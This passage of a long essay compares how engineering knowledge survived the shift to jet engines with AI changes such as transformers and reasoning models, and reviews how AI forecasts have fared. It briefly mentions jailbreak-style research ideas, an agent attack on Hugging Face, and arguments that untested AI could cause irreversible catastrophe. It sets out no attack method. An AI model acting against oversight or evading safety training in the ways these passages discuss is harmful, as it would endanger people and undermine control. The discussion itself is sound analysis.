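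The theoretical tools remained much more useful. The laws of motion and heat apply to both engines, so Jacobs's group could still use Buckingham's method when it returned to the problem with a higher speed. Whittle had no measurements of a flying turbojet, so he had to reason from the same laws. He also had a pilot's criteria, and he could see that conditions in flight favoured a turbine in ways that conditions in a power station did not.

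Good theory did not lead every engineer to choose a turbine. Jacobs knew more about high-speed flight than almost any engineer in America, yet the hybrid engine that he and his colleagues at Langley developed from 1940 used an ordinary piston engine to drive a fan inside a duct, with fuel burning behind it. They had considered a turbine but judged it too heavy and its materials and airflow problems too hard. The military turned their aircraft down in March 1943. Secrecy also held them back, because the army had told them almost nothing about Whittle's engine. *Missed Opportunities* (Negrel, 1989) instead blames the organisation, particularly NACA's strategy of getting the most out of existing technology.

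### What the old industry contributed

The historian Hermione Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016) covers production first, then development, and invention last. She argues that the established aircraft engine industry did much of the work that turned jet prototypes into usable engines, although a few outsiders usually get the credit. Rolls-Royce, for example, invested heavily in jets and drew on the skills, machines and methods it already had. Germany built about eight times as many jet engines as Britain during the war, partly because it was short of the metals that piston engines needed. Its factories used forced labour, so the engines had to be simple enough for unskilled workers to make.

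Giffard's argument fits much of the American evidence. A supercharger is a compressor, and both Whittle and von Ohain started with the centrifugal kind, which flings air outwards, because it was familiar and easier to build. General Electric had spent years on superchargers driven by exhaust gas and had developed turbine-blade alloys that could survive the heat. At Junkers in Germany, the supercharger specialist Anselm Franz designed the first turbojet with an axial compressor, in which air passes through successive rows of small blades. Even Whittle needed an established firm. According to Whittle (1945), his company ordered its first engine in June 1936 from British Thomson-Houston, a large maker of electrical machinery and steam turbines.

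An American attempt to develop jet engines without the old industry made slow progress. In 1941 NACA set up a special committee on jet propulsion under William Durand, the propeller tester. The committee excluded the three main makers of piston engines, apparently because they had an interest in the status quo, and included three makers of steam turbines. All three chose axial compressors. Vibration shook the blades loose, and only one of the three designs flew before the war ended. Meanwhile, General Electric's supercharger engineers had a jet aircraft flying by October 1942.

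This was not a fair comparison, because the supercharger engineers had Whittle's plans and an engine to copy. Axial compressors also eventually prevailed. But NASA's history concludes that the committee should have included at least one centrifugal design, and makers of piston engines would probably have proposed one. Although they knew little about how a jet should work, they knew a good deal about making light machinery that had to survive in an aircraft.

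On this account, the turbojet was radical at the top of the design hierarchy and much less radical further down. Experts on the old engine could not have designed the new one from what they knew, but once somebody gave them the operational principle, much of their knowledge of materials, compressors and production became useful again. Giffard's revision is less help to forecasters, who had to judge the engine before they knew which of their skills it would need.

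### How far designers can see ahead

Towards the end of his book, Vincenti gave a general account of how engineering knowledge grows, based on the work of the psychologist Donald Campbell. Engineers produce variations, select those that work, and preserve them for others to use. Vincenti called the variations blind because engineers cannot completely foresee whether one will work, even though they don't choose them at random. If they could, they would have nothing to learn from trying it.

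Engineers can select among ideas without trying each one in the real world. For aircraft, a calculation or a wind tunnel can stand in for flight. Neither the Wrights nor the French could see the answer in advance, but the Wrights used these easier methods to discard on the ground the kind of idea that the French had to try in the air.

The Wrights also had less to discover than the inventors of the turbojet. Arthur points out that by 1900 people already accepted the two basic principles of powered flight, lift from fixed wings and propulsion by an internal combustion engine. Four problems remained: control and stability, wing sections with good lift, a light engine and an efficient propeller. The Wrights could therefore test parts of a machine whose principle they already knew.

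Arthur rejects variation and selection as an explanation of radical inventions. He says radar did not emerge from random changes to radio circuits. But Vincenti did not propose that variation is random, and Arthur's own description of Whittle's search seems to fit Vincenti's model. In 1929 Whittle considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine that turned a propeller, and a ducted fan driven by a piston engine, and worked through the difficulties of each. Then he thought of replacing the piston engine in the last scheme with a turbine. Langley's engineers spent about three years on a machine similar to the piston-driven ducted fan, which Whittle had moved on from without building it.

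So how much designers can foresee depends on how good their substitutes for the real thing are. Machine learning engineers mostly use small training runs, which work well for minor changes to a standard model but can be misleading for a new kind of model. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer to images in 2020, it did slightly worse than the older convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, and better after training on 300 million. A team that had tried only the smaller collection would have had good evidence for rejecting the transformer.

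### Was the transformer a new principle?

Arthur counts a technology as radically novel if it achieves its purpose by a base principle that nobody had used for that purpose before. A base principle is the idea of putting some effect to use. By this test, Watt's steam engine was only an improvement on Newcomen's, though a very important one, because Watt added a separate condenser but kept the principle. Arthur admits that there are grey areas, and the transformer is in one of them.

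Before 2017 the leading translation programs were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and updated a running memory at each step. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention, which let the program look back at every word of the original sentence while it wrote the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) removed the running memory and kept the attention.

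They gave a reason that comes close to a presumptive anomaly. A recurrent network must finish one token before it starts the next, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many processors are available. A transformer layer can process all the tokens at once. For a text of *n* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, the amount of arithmetic grows roughly as

n²d for attention, and nd² for a recurrent layer

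so the ratio between them is n/d. With 512 numbers per token and a sentence of 50 tokens, attention needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. With 5,120 tokens it needs ten times as much, which is why engineers still look for cheaper kinds of attention. Recurrent networks were not failing in 2017, and they were improving. But anyone who expected longer texts and more parallel processors had a reason to expect trouble.

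The best argument for calling the transformer a new principle is that information travels through it in a different way. A recurrent network compresses earlier input into a memory and carries it forward, whereas a transformer keeps the earlier input and looks things up in it. If we take the device to be the component that connects words to one another, its operational principle changed.

The argument for calling the transformer a new arrangement is that its parts were familiar. Attention dated from 2014, the shortcuts between layers that make up the residual stream came from image recognition in 2015, and layer normalisation dated from 2016. Vaswani's team did make additions, including several attention heads working side by side and a way of marking each word's position. Even so, Henderson and Clark would probably have recognised this as an architectural innovation. Vincenti would also have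 called it radical at the level of the network, because the designers had no established practice to show that a model without recurrence would work.

Others can reasonably call the change from recurrent networks to transformers a normal step, because the training procedure, the measure of error and the purpose all stayed the same. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported in December 2017 that error falls along a smooth power law as training data grows, and their language models were recurrent. Kaplan's team at OpenAI found in 2020 that recurrent networks predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Engineers have since replaced much of the attention in some large models and found that they still work, whereas an aircraft engineer could not have replaced three quarters of a turbojet with pistons.

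I think the transformer is best described as a new arrangement with a new principle inside one component, because engineers kept using gradient descent, the same optimisers and the same processors. The knowledge they lost was mainly tricks for stabilising recurrent memory. Within a year, OpenAI had trained its first GPT model on the new arrangement.

Several groups saw the same limitation. Facebook researchers published a translation system that used convolutions instead of recurrence a month before Google published its own. The Google researchers had good grounds to expect faster training and better translation, because they had measured both. Their larger model trained in three and a half days on eight processors and beat the previous best English–German score by more than two points. They also planned to try images, audio and video, but "Attention Is All You Need" does not forecast a general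 assistant.

### Were reasoning models a new principle?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, it solved 74 per cent of the problems in single attempts, compared with 12 per cent for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed little about the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in detail. In its purest version, a model that had only learned to predict text attempted problems with known answers, and a program checked the results. The core of such training is an old rule:

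θ ← θ + η(R − b)∇log p(y)

Here *y* is the text of one attempt and p(y) is the probability the model gives it. *R* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and *b* is the average of *R*. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, a correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. DeepSeek used a more elaborate version of this rule. Its model's success rate on the same competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70, without any human examples of reasoning in this stage of training.

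On one view this was ordinary development. Ronald Williams had published the basic rule in 1992, and by 2022 companies were routinely using reinforcement learning to make language models follow instructions. Also in 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that large models solve more problems when the prompt contains worked examples with intermediate steps. Zelikman and colleagues had models generate reasoning, then trained them on the attempts that reached the right answer. Each step to o1 was fairly small, and the network was still a transformer.

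On another view, the operational principle had changed. A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, because information passes through its layers once. A 60-layer model that answers immediately can use at most 60 sequential layer steps to find the answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens, using each as input for the next, it can use up to 600,000. The model now uses text to work out an answer as well as to present it. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model write for longer, whereas before they had to train a bigger one.

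But Arthur's test depends on when the principle was new, and Wei's prompts already used this effect in 2022. A better comparison may be penicillin, another of Arthur's cases. Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928 and saw a use for it, but it took a team of biochemists and 13 years to make a drug. Reinforcement learning similarly turned a modest effect of prompting into a dependable one.

Connecting known components (a pretrained transformer, an automatic checker and a rule for learning from success) in a training loop is what Henderson and Clark mean by a new arrangement. This seems to me the most accurate of the three classifications. It also fits DeepSeek's quick success, since a company with a good language model already had most of what it needed. Someone who judges by the result rather than the design may still call the change radical, and Vincenti's definitions don't specify how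 much a new effect at one level must change before the whole device counts as new.

Some people did expect it, reasoning from neighbouring fields. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex and found that a tenfold increase in computing during training could replace about a fifteenfold increase during play. Noam Brown had built poker programs that played far better when they searched before betting. When he joined OpenAI in 2023, he said publicly that a general version of this method could bring huge benefits, even if it made answers a thousand times slower. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted in June 2024 that a relatively small amount of further training would teach models to use long stretches of thinking. His forecast is less impressive because he may have known what his former colleagues were trying.

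Yann LeCun had a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. In talks in 2023 he argued that a language model's errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off the right track, an answer of *n* tokens stays on it with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

which for an error rate of 1 per cent and 1,000 tokens is about 0.004 per cent. Longer answers should therefore be hopeless. Reasoning models write far longer ones and do better, partly because they often notice a mistake and go back. Like Buckingham, LeCun did the arithmetic correctly. His mistake was to assume that a model which had gone wrong could not recover, and he could have tested that only with a model trained to do so.

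## How forecasts about AI have fared

Buckingham and LeCun are memorable because their predictions failed, and Andy Jones because his came true. Cases picked out afterwards cannot show how often such predictions succeed. Measuring that requires forecasts recorded before the outcome, including those that failed. Researchers have collected several sets of these, ranging from programmers' guesses about how much time a tool will save them this week to scientists' estimates of the year when machines will outdo people at everything.

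### Programmers and their own tools

In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of AI tools that were already on sale. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The trial went as follows:

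1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on a task.
3. The developer did the work, recorded the screen and reported the time. Those who could use AI mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The researchers compared 136 tasks that allowed AI with 110 that did not, and adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

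They calculated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers expected −24 per cent. The result was +19 per cent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39. METR had also paid 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists for forecasts, and paid more for accurate ones. The table applies everybody's figures to a task that takes an hour without AI.

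| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Economists, beforehand | 37 |
| Machine learning experts, beforehand | 37 |
| Developers, beforehand | 46 |
| Developers, afterwards | 48 |
| Measured | 71 |

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, and their time estimates correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they got the direction of the tool's effect wrong, and using it for months hardly changed their minds. One likely reason is that, unlike Durand and Lesley, who could test two propellers in the same wind, the developers did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with and without the tool.

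This forecast required no guess about future technology. The model was an ordinary transformer and the projects were years old, but using them together was fairly new. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliable output (developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions), and project knowledge that the AI did not use. Somebody can train language models for years without learning much about any of these, and the machine learning experts' forecasts were no better than the economists'.

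METR (2025) studied only sixteen people working on mature projects, so its results can't establish whether AI speeds up programming in general. METR considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the claim that AI slows developers down.

The follow-up justified this caution. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the ten developers returning from the first trial took 18 per cent less time (interval from −38 to +9), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (from −15 to +9). METR calls this evidence unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. The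 trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI saves the most time. A forum re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the context.

The developers' original forecast of −24 per cent lies well inside the later interval for the returning group. If METR is right that the true saving has grown, the forecast was badly wrong for the tools available in the spring of 2025 but roughly right for those available within a year, without any improvement in the developers' method of forecasting.

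### Which idea will work

Practitioners should do best when they predict the results of experiments in their own field. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a test of 25 experts. They read about pairs of research ideas, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, and predicted which of the two would score higher on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from published papers, and random guessing would be right half the time. On language-processing research, a version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on such pairs and could search the literature was right 64.4 per cent of the time. It beat the experts "by a large margin", so they can't have been far above 50 per cent.

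All of this is normal design in Vincenti's sense, and the experts still found it hard. The test was harder than everyday judgement, though, because both ideas in a pair came from conference papers, so the hopeless ones were already gone. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes researchers as routinely forming useful intuitions from earlier work. Researchers may be able to tell a sensible idea from a silly one this way and still be unable to pick the better of two sensible ones. If even experienced people cannot predict which of two similar ideas will work better, Hugging Face's habit of testing changes one at a time makes sense.

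*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a smaller forecast, in which twelve coauthors estimated the chance that AI agents would write a paper good enough for the researchers who had originally worked on the question. The forecasters knew how the software around the agents worked, but not what the questions were. Seven gave the agents a chance of 30 per cent or less, four said 40 to 60 per cent, and one said 95 per cent. Most expected the agents to fall short in creativity and judgement, and only one expected poor execution to be the main problem. The agents handled all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers.

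That seems to support the cautious majority, but two papers are very little evidence. Somebody who gave each paper an independent 30 per cent chance of success would expect both to fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The result is strong evidence only against the forecaster who said 95 per cent, which by the same calculation implied a one in 400 chance that both would fail.

### Benchmarks a few years ahead

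In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who have predicted all kinds of events unusually well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of the 38 concern AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

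| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The three benchmark scores came mostly from transformers that were larger and better trained than those of 2022. The Olympiad result came from reasoning models, which the forecasters of 2022 had never seen. On average, the experts gave the benchmark scores a 30 per cent chance and the medal 8.6 per cent, while the superforecasters gave them 12 per cent and 2.3 per cent. So both groups did worse on the outcome that depended on a new arrangement.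 But the medal was a single question, and it may have sounded more outlandish than a high score.

The experts' lead on the AI questions may have come from optimism about their field rather than better knowledge of it. On the same tournament's climate questions, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

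Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse and would have placed around the third percentile of the tournament. Neither individual forecasters from either group nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a formula that extended the current trend. The formula was hard to beat because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

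The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. At the end of 2025 it asked how well the best model would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts forecast. The published highlights don't give medians for superforecasters and the public on this question. Across the whole survey, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect more progress.

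GPT-5.2 was one more reasoning model in a line of them, so the experts missed a step within the existing design. But the test is tiny. A comment on the post explains that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and three different ones between them. At that size the standard error is

√(0.33 × 0.67 / 15) ≈ 12 percentage points

and the experts' 14 per cent for 2026 amounts to two problems. They were too low, but the miss looks more dramatic in percentages than it was.

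### When machines will do everything

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports the year by which the researchers as a whole gave this a 50 per cent chance:

| Survey | Year |
| --- | --- |
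| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so even the newest forecast was 21 months old when it came out. Over eight years, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18, and all three changes moved the expected date earlier. If researchers had been weighing the evidence well, some surprises should have pushed the date back, although three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four.

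Most of the change in researchers' predicted dates came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In that period OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model of a known kind trained to hold a conversation. No new principle appeared from which researchers could have learned much about the 2040s, so their dates may depend a good deal on how impressive current products are.

Wording makes a larger difference than any of these events. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may explain part of it. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, and AI Impacts remarked that the two questions had, "as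 always", got very different answers.

Comparing surveys raises the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey with an easier target: an AI system that outperforms a very good professional on 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. Both are later than the date from AI Impacts' survey, which had a harder target and was taken more than a year earlier. The two surveys had different panels, and the Institute's panel was predicting when most of its members would agree that such a system exists, which may be some time after it does. Even the people who write such questions can misdescribe them, as the Institute did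 in a report it corrected in 2025 after readers noticed the error.

The researchers' forecast date moves by half a century when the question changes slightly, so it is of little use for predicting when to expect the event. The forecasts do show that researchers take the possibility seriously, and more seriously than they did in 2016.

### Trends that ignore the design

METR also measures the length of task that AI can complete. Its researchers collect software tasks, record how long skilled people need for each, and find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. They call this the model's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days

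H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, of January 2026, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 (August 2025) has one of 214. Over the whole series, which goes back to 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. That rate would have taken GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to about 80 by the time GPT-5 came out.

The extrapolation is too low by a factor of 2.7. That is still closer than the tournament's forecasters came on the Olympiad, and it takes no knowledge of how either model works. Reasoning models arrived between the two, and scores kept rising, but faster. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index, in which the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for the full release of o1 in December 2024, a gain of 16.5 points in 21 months. Twenty-one months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167,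 a gain of nearly 25 points.

The METR line and the Epoch index record what the best available system can do, whatever its design, while a scaling law for loss is tied to one kind of network. The METR and Epoch trends can continue through a change of design because companies put their money and staff into whatever works, and turn to another method when one yields less. This explanation is reasonable but untested, and it would hold only as long as there is a better method to find and companies can pay for it.

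Some of the apparent success comes from hindsight. METR first published its measure in March 2025, six months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, so its researchers fitted the trend line to a change that had already happened. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in its index to about April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale, so reasoning models probably don't account for all of it. Reasoning models also combine known parts in a new arrangement. The trend has not yet been tested by a new principle of operation, the kind of change that the 1940 committee on gas turbines misjudged.

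The rate is uncertain too. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are around four months. Over one year, the horizon grows as follows:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Four months | 8 times |
| 89 days | 17 times |

Forecasters on the Institute's panel seem to have leaned towards the slow rate. In April 2026 the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 per cent reliability, a stricter measure than METR's usual one. For the end of the year, experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, which is roughly one doubling every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Starting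 from Mythos, even a doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in early 2027, so unless the trend is about to slow sharply, most of the panel was too pessimistic. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group this time, but in the 2022 tournament they had been less optimistic than the experts.

It may be hard to find out who is right, because the measurements are becoming unreliable for the most capable models. METR puts Mythos's ordinary horizon at 16 hours or more, and says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks in a collection, the results give little more than a lower bound on its horizon. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. An error of that size hardly affects a trend that spans years, but it does affect a claim that progress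 sped up last quarter.

Even a perfect trend line would be of little help to an engineer deciding what to build. It could be used to predict how long a task the next system may manage, but not how the system will work, which tasks it will fail, or whether it will do something nobody asked for. The trend line might be enough for a finance ministry, but a team that has to make the system safe needs the other information too.

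### Forecasts nobody can score yet

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 134 still have no answer, and the next batch is due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. AI Impacts' researchers named 2042, so their forecast can't be checked for many years. Some forecasts in the 2023 survey can be checked sooner. Researchers gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model.

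The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations near zero between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions that had resolved and their views on the risks of this century. This removes the obvious way of ranking long-range views, which is by the forecasters' short-run accuracy, but it doesn't make those views worthless.

None of these studies properly compares people who build AI systems with people who don't. The Institute's "experts" include economists and policy researchers. METR's machine learning experts were a mix of academics and staff of leading companies. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at six leading venues. Only about 10 per cent of those it invited in 2024 replied, and employees of the leading companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less at these venues. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario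 Analysis* (2026), lists tracking the accuracy of different kinds of forecaster as a priority.

A fair test would ask the same questions on the same day of engineers who train large models and of people who follow the field as closely but don't build models. Some questions would be about the current design and could be scored soon, and others would be ones that can't be settled without a new design. But the engineers best placed to take part work for companies that would rather not reveal what they expect from their next model.

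## The argument that knowledge of normal design cannot foretell radical design

Nobody has yet put the same questions to builders and outsiders in this way, so people who distrust engineers' long-range views usually rely on an argument about the limits of engineering knowledge. It has three premises:

1. The AI systems that matter most for long-run forecasts will be radical designs.
2. Knowledge from normal design holds only for devices with the same operational principle and normal configuration.
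3. Outside those conditions, such knowledge is no evidence at all.

It follows that we can learn nothing about those systems from what practitioners know. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Each premise has a weaker version that is easy to accept, but the conclusion does not follow from the weaker versions.

### Will the important systems be radical designs?

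Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that future AI systems might not be radically new in design. He used "prosaic AI" for a system that can do what people do but involves no new ideas about how intelligence works. Its developers would apply far more computing power to known methods, such as reinforcement learning. He put the chance of this above 10 per cent, and thought that safety researchers should concentrate on this case. He also expected that a system with some new ideas in it would still use many of the old techniques, so safety research on prosaic AI would probably still apply.

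Many developers now plan as if he was right. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote, in *When AI builds itself*, that if the trend in task length holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. A trend like this can continue through a change of design, so the forecast does not assume that AI systems will still be transformers. If AI systems take over much of the research, they may find a new design sooner than people would. Those who expect the most from today's methods would then have a reason to expect radical designs soon afterwards.

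Yann LeCun does not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026).

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, is less dismissive. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now back in an age of research. Companies had liked scaling, he said, because they knew that more data and computing would give them a better model, which made it a low-risk way to invest. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he then clarified on X that scaling would continue to bring improvements,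 but "something important" would still be missing.

Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years, but it cannot have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, which people also learn from few examples. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, which a machine could also have. He conceded that human neurons may do more computing than we think, in which case scale could explain part of the difference. He has an interest in this view because his company raised $3 billion to pursue new ideas, while companies that have spent far more on data centres have an interest in the opposite view.

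Progress since that interview does not settle the question. Epoch AI's index kept rising until September 2026 at about the same rate as before. This is evidence against predictions that progress would stall, but Sutskever had said that it wouldn't.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, describes a possible new principle more precisely. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects a shift to "brain-like AGI", in which all competent behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. He argues that competent behaviour in today's language models comes largely from imitating people, and he thinks this is why it is easy to make them helpful and honest. If he is right, much of developers' experience in making models helpful might not apply to brain-like AGI.

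The line between the two may be less sharp than this contrast suggests. Sutskever believes, based on what people say on Twitter, that companies already use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for learning from text. A model that first imitates people and then goes through a lot of reinforcement learning is somewhere in between. Developers could rely more on reinforcement learning every year without anyone announcing a new design.

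How likely a new principle is depends mostly on how far ahead the forecast looks. In 2006 the leading programs for recognising pictures used features that people had designed by hand, and few researchers worked on neural networks. After 2012 neural networks replaced those programs. Suppose we count this as one change of principle in twenty years, and assume that such changes happen at random at that rate. The chance of at least one in the next *t* years is then

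1 − e^(−t/20)

This gives 14 per cent for three years, 39 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for twenty. One event is a weak basis for a rate. The field now has many more researchers, which might bring the next change sooner, and much more money invested in the present design, which might delay it. But on these figures, one person could reasonably reject the first premise for 2029 and accept it for 2046.

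People also disagree about what counts as radical. In a passage reproduced in *Normal Design*, Vincenti quotes a reader who said that for every highly innovative aircraft designer there are thousands of engineers "designing from combinations of off-the-shelf technologies", which they test and refine until they work. By that standard, a company that connects a known language model to known tools is doing normal design, although Henderson and Clark might call the result an architectural innovation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe AI systems as both an evolution and a step change, because these systems often automate existing procedures but work differently from earlier systems.

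### Systems that are too dangerous to test

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think the move from normal to radical design matters less than the move to systems strong enough to do catastrophic harm. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test their safety methods only on weaker systems. The methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. On this view, it makes little difference whether that system is a new kind of device or just a larger transformer, because either could do more harm than any system the methods were tested on.

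Soares made part of this case earlier, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expected that the fastest way to build more powerful systems would continue to reveal little about how they work. He also argued that without a mature science of AI, people cannot build a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions to safety problems from fake ones. If so, a regulator would be no better able than the developers to judge an untested method.

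In 2022, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two ways of thinking about such risks. People who take an engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. People who take a philosophical approach think about very advanced systems in the limit, and use thought experiments that sound implausible today. Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the second group. Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers undervalued the philosophical approach, because larger systems can behave in qualitatively new ways. But he also argued that experimental findings often hold for much larger systems than those studied, if people think carefully about what the findings really are.

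Patel told Sutskever that he could think of no other discipline in which people had made the product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes and Linux became reliable, he argued, because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever, who had been considering building a superintelligence without releasing anything first, replied that he would introduce even that system gradually.

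Aeroplanes became safer because engineers were still around to investigate each crash. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing as a strategy for new technologies, but they say that it does not directly apply when a failure would be irreversible. In those cases they suggest detecting early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls in time. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like such a near miss, since investigators could study it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this shows only that the agents involved were still weak enough to study. That is true, but by that reasoning no incident we survive could count against their view. The best test of their view may be whether the failures of weak systems help engineers to predict the failures of somewhat stronger ones.

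### "Normal" in another sense

In 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to contrast AI with a separate, superintelligent species, which is not Vincenti's sense of the word, and they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They think people can remain in control of AI and that it will change the economy over decades.

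A device can be normal in one of these senses but not the other. The turbojet was a radical design, but airlines adopted it at an ordinary pace, and governments regulated it. A transformer ten times as large would be a normal design by Vincenti's definition, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that something like it could kill everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends very little on how AI systems work. Part of their evidence is that factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories. They would probably have faced the same delay with a different kind of motor. So a forecaster can know something relevant about future AI even if every current design disappears. But people decided how fast to install motors, and the old record would be a poorer guide if AI systems themselves did much of the work of adoption.

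### Which knowledge survives

Engineers lose some kinds of knowledge when a design changes and keep others. The table applies Vincenti's six categories to the two larger departures from a proven design.

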